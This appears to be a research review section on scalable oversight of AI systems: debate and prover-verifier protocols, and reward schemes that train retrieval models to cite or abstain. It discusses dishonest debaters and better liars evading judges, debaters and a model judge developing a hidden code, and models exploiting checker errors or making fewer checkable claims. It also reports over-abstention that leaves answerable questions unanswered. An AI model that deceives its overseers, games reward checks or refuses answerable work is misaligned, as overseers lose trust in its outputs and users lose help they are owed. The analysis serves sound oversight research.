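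*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses the problem for tasks that a model can carry out step by step, including steps that ask for a person's judgement. One example is a long legal contract in which an expert would have to approve every passage. The honest debater needs only enough computing power to follow the procedure, and the dishonest one gains no advantage from having far more. Because the honest debater has done the same steps, it can point to one that its opponent misreported, and the judge asks a person about that step alone. Under these protocols, the debater with the right answer always has the higher expected reward, even if it can only use efficient strategies.

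Some procedures involve chance, for instance because two experts might disagree. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the protocol for these. The first debater claims that the procedure returns "yes" with probability at least 2/3. At each step, it states the probability of the next result. The second debater can end the debate by challenging any of these probabilities, which the judge then tests by querying the oracle. If the second debater never makes a challenge, the first debater wins. The paper's result holds only if small changes in the oracle's probabilities can't change the outcome too sharply.

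*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for every problem debate can decide, the judge needs to look at only a logarithmic number of places in the transcript. The judges in the QuALITY experiments read the whole debate and formed an overall opinion, so this proof doesn't apply to their verdicts.

The honest debater also needs an efficient procedure. A model may recognise the right answer without being able to break its reasoning into steps a person could check. Brown-Cohen and others proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a further response. According to Elasky and colleagues, it is meant to reduce the risk from arguments that are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate. They also mention a 2025 outline of a case that debate training could produce honest systems, though that case still relied on assumptions about obfuscated arguments.

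### Doing without the opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate requires two equally capable models, suitable incentives and at least one honest side. They ask when a single prover is enough, even if the task involves an oracle.

Their first answer covers robust computations, in which the result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a verdict depends on 10,000 expert judgements and would stay the same if 1% of them were wrong. A prover who wants to change the verdict has to falsify more than 100 judgements, and 299 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The verifier also has to know that the prover asked the expert the right questions, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. The prover therefore sends a checksum of its records at the start, which makes them hard to change once checking begins.

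The second answer covers oracles that are low-degree polynomials. Any database can be converted into this form, and the verifier then needs only one query to it. This could cover an exact search for words across a large archive, but not an expert's judgement about what each clause means, which has no known algebraic structure of this kind.

Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can cover every computation that uses an oracle. If a result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier would have to check all the answers, so the protocol would save it no work.

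The claim that nothing else in the file extends the ten-day limit is fragile in this way, because one clause can overturn it and random checks will probably miss that clause. Debate therefore has an advantage on this kind of question if the opponent can find the clause, though two copies of the same model might both overlook it.

These protocols are also far from practical use. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tested a later prover-verifier protocol, and at the largest sizes the prover did about 60 times as much work as a direct calculation would take. Some of the test tasks were simple majority votes, whose results the verifier could have estimated from a similar number of random samples without a prover.

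### Right verdicts from uninformative evidence

The Merlin-Arthur bound uses Arthur's error rates to set a minimum on how informative Merlin's evidence must be. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which a judge's accuracy in debate doesn't support a similar bound.

The example amounts to a set of cards, each with an odd number in red and an even number in blue. The two numbers differ by one, and Arthur has to say which is larger. Except at the ends of the range, every number appears on two cards, one for each answer. For example, a red 3 appears with a blue 2 on one card and a blue 4 on another. A single number therefore has a precision of 0.5 and gives no information about the answer.

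In the debate, Merlin and Morgana can each show Arthur one number from the same card. Merlin always shows the smaller one. If Morgana shows the other, Arthur sees the whole card. If she shows the same number or nothing, he assumes the number he sees is the smaller one. He is right every time, although neither number is informative by itself.

The code fails if Arthur has to judge each number separately, because Morgana can then show him only the larger number, which he will mistake for the smaller. The lowest error rate Merlin and Arthur can achieve in that game is one third for both completeness and soundness. With κ equal to 2 for this dataset, the bound guarantees a precision of only 1/6, which is below the true precision of 0.5.

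The code in this example does no harm if the only aim is a correct verdict from this particular Arthur, since Morgana cannot mislead him. It matters if someone else has to rely on the evidence. An auditor who saw only the red 3 would learn nothing, and a new judge who didn't know the code could only guess. The risk is greatest when a model judge trains together with the debaters, because they can then develop such a code.

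Human judges can also reach the right verdict for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that their judges caught GPT-4 partly because it lied clumsily or, when questioned, produced good arguments for the other side. A model that lied better would not give judges these clues, so accuracy measured with GPT-4 would overstate how well judges would do against it.

Khan and colleagues' test with quotations alone is therefore more reassuring than the overall accuracy figures. Their judge did best when it saw only quotations from the story, so the quotations probably carried real information about the answer. But the judge saw both sides' quotations together, so the result doesn't show that the winning side's quotations would have been enough on their own.

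## Do simpler checks against the documents work as well?

Much of the benefit in the debate experiments came from verified quotations, which a checker can examine without an opponent. Many methods for training grounded answers use only a checker. A person or a model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but no adversary looks for documents that would mislead the model. These methods are often simpler than Merlin-Arthur training, and some have sharply reduced wrong answers.

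### Checking quotations and citations

An early example is GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in 2022. It supported each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. DeepMind had people compare pairs of answers, trained a reward model to predict their preferences, and then used reinforcement learning to train GopherCite to score well with the reward model. Human raters judged 80% of its answers to a set of factual questions to be high quality. When it declined to answer the third of the questions it was least sure about, they judged 90% of the remaining answers to be high quality.

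In CaLM (2024), a large model answers a question with citations, and a smaller model then answers it from the cited passages alone. If their answers differ, the large model revises its own. The smaller model has memorised less, so its answer is more likely to come from the passages than from memory. CaLM runs at inference time and doesn't train either model.

Trust-Align trains a model to refuse as well as to cite. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, call a question answerable if the retrieved documents support at least one claim in the answer key. Their overall score is the average of three parts:

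- **Refusal:** whether the model answers the answerable questions and refuses the rest.
- **Correctness:** how many of the answer key's claims it gives, counting only claims that the documents support.
- **Citation:** whether the cited documents support each statement, and whether any citations are unnecessary. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, makes this check.

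The refusal part averages two F1 scores (each the harmonic mean of precision and recall), one for answering and one for refusing. In one test set, QAMPARI, 295 of 1,000 questions were answerable. A model that answers every question gets an F1 of 45.6% for answering and zero for refusing, which averages 22.8%. A model that refuses every question does better on this part, averaging 41.4%, but scores zero on the other two parts.

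Song and colleagues used 19,000 pairs of responses for direct preference optimization, a training method that makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. The preferred response combines the answer key's claims with citations, or refuses if the question is unanswerable. The other response is an actual mistake by a fine-tuned model, such as answering without evidence or citing the wrong document. To create unanswerable cases, they replaced the useful documents with similar ones that lacked the answer.

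The table compares the result with FRONT, an earlier method for training models to cite. Both used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Test set | Answerable | FRONT answers | FRONT's score | Trust-Align answers | Trust-Align's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64% | 99% | 56.7 | 56% | 69.2 |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 100% | 18.9 | 22% | 55.0 |
| ELI5 | 21% | 100% | 27.2 | 16% | 44.9 |

Much of this gain comes from learning to refuse. When Song and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from training, the model answered every question in ASQA, and its score on that dataset fell to 59.0.

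The trained model can also be too cautious. On ExpertQA, a test set from outside the training data, it scored 54.9, slightly above GPT-4's 54.7, but answered only 16% of the questions. A baseline that answered every question scored 23.9% for refusal, which implies that about 31% of the questions were answerable, so the trained model left at least about half of those unanswered.

Counting only claims that the documents support removes the extra credit a model could get for adding others from memory. If the answer key has four claims and the documents contain two, only those two count. But the model can still post-rationalize by recalling those two claims and citing documents that match, and an entailment model can't detect this. The entailment model also helped to select the training pairs. If it consistently makes the same kind of error, training may teach the answering model to exploit that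 error, and the score won't show the problem.

### When guessing stops paying

A simpler approach is to change the reward. Rewarding only correct answers can make a model abstain far less often, as *EchoSpec* (2026) shows for search agents, which look for their own documents. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of test questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. After at most 100 training steps with a reward for matching the answer key, it abstained on 3% to 14% of them.

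Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs w and abstaining earns a. A guess that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p)w on average, so guessing pays when

p > (a + w)/(1 + w).

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) set w to 1 and a to 0, which gives the same 50% threshold as Vempala's scoring example. They also tried other rewards for abstaining. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved text.

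| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Right | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Raising the reward from −1 to 0 cut the share of wrong answers by 20 percentage points and the share of right answers by less than four. Raising it again to 0.5 removed more right answers than wrong ones. Before training, the model got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong.

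Training again uses GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. When wrong answers outnumber right ones in a group of answers to one question, the group's average reward is below zero. Abstaining then scores above average, so the update encourages it, whereas the update discourages it if right answers outnumber wrong ones. This lets the model's tendency to abstain change with its ability, without anyone labelling in advance which questions it can't answer.

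The method needs an answer key and a reliable way to compare answers with it. Wei and colleagues used a language model to make the comparison. When they replaced it with simple rules, the trained model gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of questions, but its score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was −3.6, so it got essentially nothing right and abstained on about 96% of the questions. A likely reason is that the rules rejected correct answers worded differently from the key, so even a model that knew the answer did better by abstaining.

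The reward depends on whether an answer is right, not on whether the documents support it. Wei and colleagues also trained the model without documents. Its wrong answers on CRAG fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while its right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. This is useful, but without documents the model can only have learned to judge its own memory.

Suppose the retriever misses the ten-day clause in the supplier contract, but the model has learned that such deadlines are usually short and assigns a 70% probability to the notice being too late. Answering "too late" gets an average reward of 0.4, compared with zero for abstaining. TruthRL therefore rewards the guess, although the retrieved text doesn't show whether the notice was too late.

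### Rewards that depend on the question

The reward for abstaining can also vary from one question to the next, as it does for the search agents in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns r, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining when its chance of being right is above r.

A fixed r worked badly when training started from a model with no practice in searching. Even with r = 0.05, the model learned to abstain 99.9% of the time, although a 6% chance of being right should have been enough to justify an answer. GRPO probably contributed because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average whether r is 0.05 or 0.9. On questions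 the model never gets right, a tiny reward for abstaining therefore pushes it towards abstaining as strongly as a large one.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data was no more reliable. When these questions made up 30% of the data, a model first trained on 5,000 searches by a stronger model abstained on only 2% of the test questions, while the model without that earlier training abstained on 52%.

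Zhang, Fan and colleagues instead estimate the model's success rate p on each training question, using a version trained without rewards for abstaining. The base reward for abstaining is

r = 1 − p^γ.

They call γ the "courage" factor. With γ at 1, guessing pays above a success rate of 50%. With γ at 0.2, their preferred value, it pays above about 25%:

| Estimated success rate | Reward for abstaining |
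|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 25% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.04 |

A correction then lowers this reward if the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it if the model abstains less often.

On three sets of questions that require several facts, this changed the practised model's results as follows (per 1,000 questions, averaged over the sets):

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstains | Wrong |
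|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 12 | 436 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 239 | 273 |
| Varies with the question | 529 | 192 | 279 |

The variable reward prevented nearly as many errors as the fixed one and kept 41 more correct answers. Zhang, Fan and colleagues tested it mainly on one 7-billion-parameter model.

It also requires an answer key and an extra run through the training questions to estimate p. During training, a language model rates the agent's citations as well as its answers, which gives the agent some reason to use what it finds. But r depends on the question, not on whether a particular search succeeded. Suppose the agent usually gets a question right, so that p is 80% and r is 0.04. If one search finds nothing and the agent has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.10 on average and abstaining earns 0.04. Before the batch correction, the agent therefore gets a higher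 average reward for answering without evidence, even though it should abstain.

### A checker that cannot see the answer

Both of these reward methods require a known correct answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *MARCH* by having a model check its answers against the documents. They argue that a checker shown the original answer tends to accept it because it sounds coherent, so their checker sees only the documents and a list of questions.

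One language model plays three roles, with a different prompt for each:

1. The Solver reads the question and documents and writes an answer.
2. The Proposer turns each important number in the answer into a question whose answer is that number.
3. The Checker answers these questions from the documents, without seeing the Solver's answer.

For example, the Solver might output, "The limit is ten working days and the letter came after 15, so the notice was too late." The Proposer then generates questions about how many working days the contract allows and how many had passed. If the retriever missed the ten-day clause, the Checker should respond that it cannot answer the first question, which shows that the Solver's figure of ten is unsupported.

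The reward is 0 if all the Checker's answers match the Solver's numbers and −1 if any differ. The Checker answers several times, and Li and colleagues use its most common answer. They then use the reward to train the model on both the Solver's and the Checker's output.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on either biomedical questions or general ones that require several facts. Its average score on two tests of consistency with source documents (RAGTruth and FaithBench) rose from 55.2% to about 75% with either training set. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a long document supports the whole response, the score rose from 57.1% to 85.2% with the biomedical questions and 80.1% with the general ones. These gains are large for training without an answer key, but they are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with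 the best average on the same benchmarks.

Penalising any mismatch gave an average score of 61.3% across seven tests, compared with 55.5% for a penalty proportional to the share of wrong numbers. Training the Checker as well as the Solver helped mostly on questions that require several facts, but it lowered the FACTS Grounding score from 80.1% to 76.6%. Li and colleagues don't report a version in which the Checker could see the answer, so it is unclear how much hiding the answer contributed.

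### How the model can satisfy this checker

The all-or-nothing reward encourages the model to make fewer claims that the Checker can test. If each number has an independent 95% chance of matching, an answer with ten numbers passes 60% of the time, and one with three numbers passes 86%. An answer with no numbers, such as "The notice was in time", always passes and gets the highest reward, even though the Checker never checks the deadline.

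Li and colleagues saw a version of this problem. The Proposer asked fewer questions as training continued, especially when the Checker was learning too. Requiring at least three questions kept the number much steadier. But the Proposer can meet that quota with easy questions, and the rule doesn't cover claims without numbers.

One of their own examples shows how much the check can miss. The Solver made seven points about a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe, but the Proposer's five questions were all about percentages. None covered the claim that patients don't respond to levodopa, a standard drug for Parkinson's disease. The Solver had also written that 52–59% of patients have hallucinations. The Checker found the two figures in different documents, for different groups of patients, but accepted them as a single range because the Proposer's questions had described them that way.

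Hiding the answer also doesn't remove mistakes that the Solver and Checker share. Since they are the same model, both may misread a table in the same way or repeat the same figure from their training data. Training rewards them for agreeing, whether or not the documents support the answer. Neither role is rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes, so the scheme has no counterpart to Morgana.

### What an adaptive adversary adds

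The papers by Song, Wei, Zhang, Fan, Li and their colleagues don't compare their methods with training against an adversarial prover. Deiseroth and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning as the baseline for Merlin-Arthur training. Published scores for the two approaches also come from different models and tests, so they can't show which works better. The main argument for using an adversary is what it does during training.

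Morgana searches for whatever misleads the current model. Hiding sentences at random takes less compute. Suppose a 40-sentence contract has one sentence that settles the question and one that suggests a wrong answer. Hiding 24 sentences at random removes the deciding sentence and keeps the misleading one only about a quarter of the time. In 40% of cases the deciding sentence remains, so abstention would be the wrong target, and identifying those cases would require annotations.

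If a dataset marks the evidence, a developer can simply delete it. Trust-Align's similar but unhelpful documents serve much the same purpose, and *EchoSpec* also uses versions of a question's documents with the evidence deleted or rewritten. These examples take little effort to reuse once they exist, but they don't change as the model improves. A model may learn to abstain on all of them and still be misled by a different clause, which Morgana could find. This advantage depends on Morgana's selections remaining good, and they became less reliable late in training. I would therefore most like to see a comparison with deleting marked evidence, which might provide most of the benefit without an adversary.

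Merlin and Morgana lengthen each training step, but this is a weaker objection than it seems because MARCH and TruthRL also need extra computation. For every training question, MARCH has the model write an answer, turn it into questions and answer those questions several times. TruthRL needs a language model to judge each attempt.

An adversary also provides a harder test. TruthRL's 19.4% error rate on CRAG is an average over text from an ordinary retriever. Wei and colleagues also examined a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, and their model abstained on 84.5% of these and was wrong on the other 15.5%. This is encouraging, but nobody had chosen the documents to mislead the model.

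A developer could run Merlin and Morgana on a model trained by any of these methods, since the test needs only an answer key and access to the model's probabilities. This would be a fairer comparison than each method's own benchmarks, especially with strict soundness and a search procedure that wasn't used to train any of the models. It could also give each model a grounding score, though κ and α would still be unmeasured. Search agents would need a different procedure, because hiding a passage can change what they search for next.
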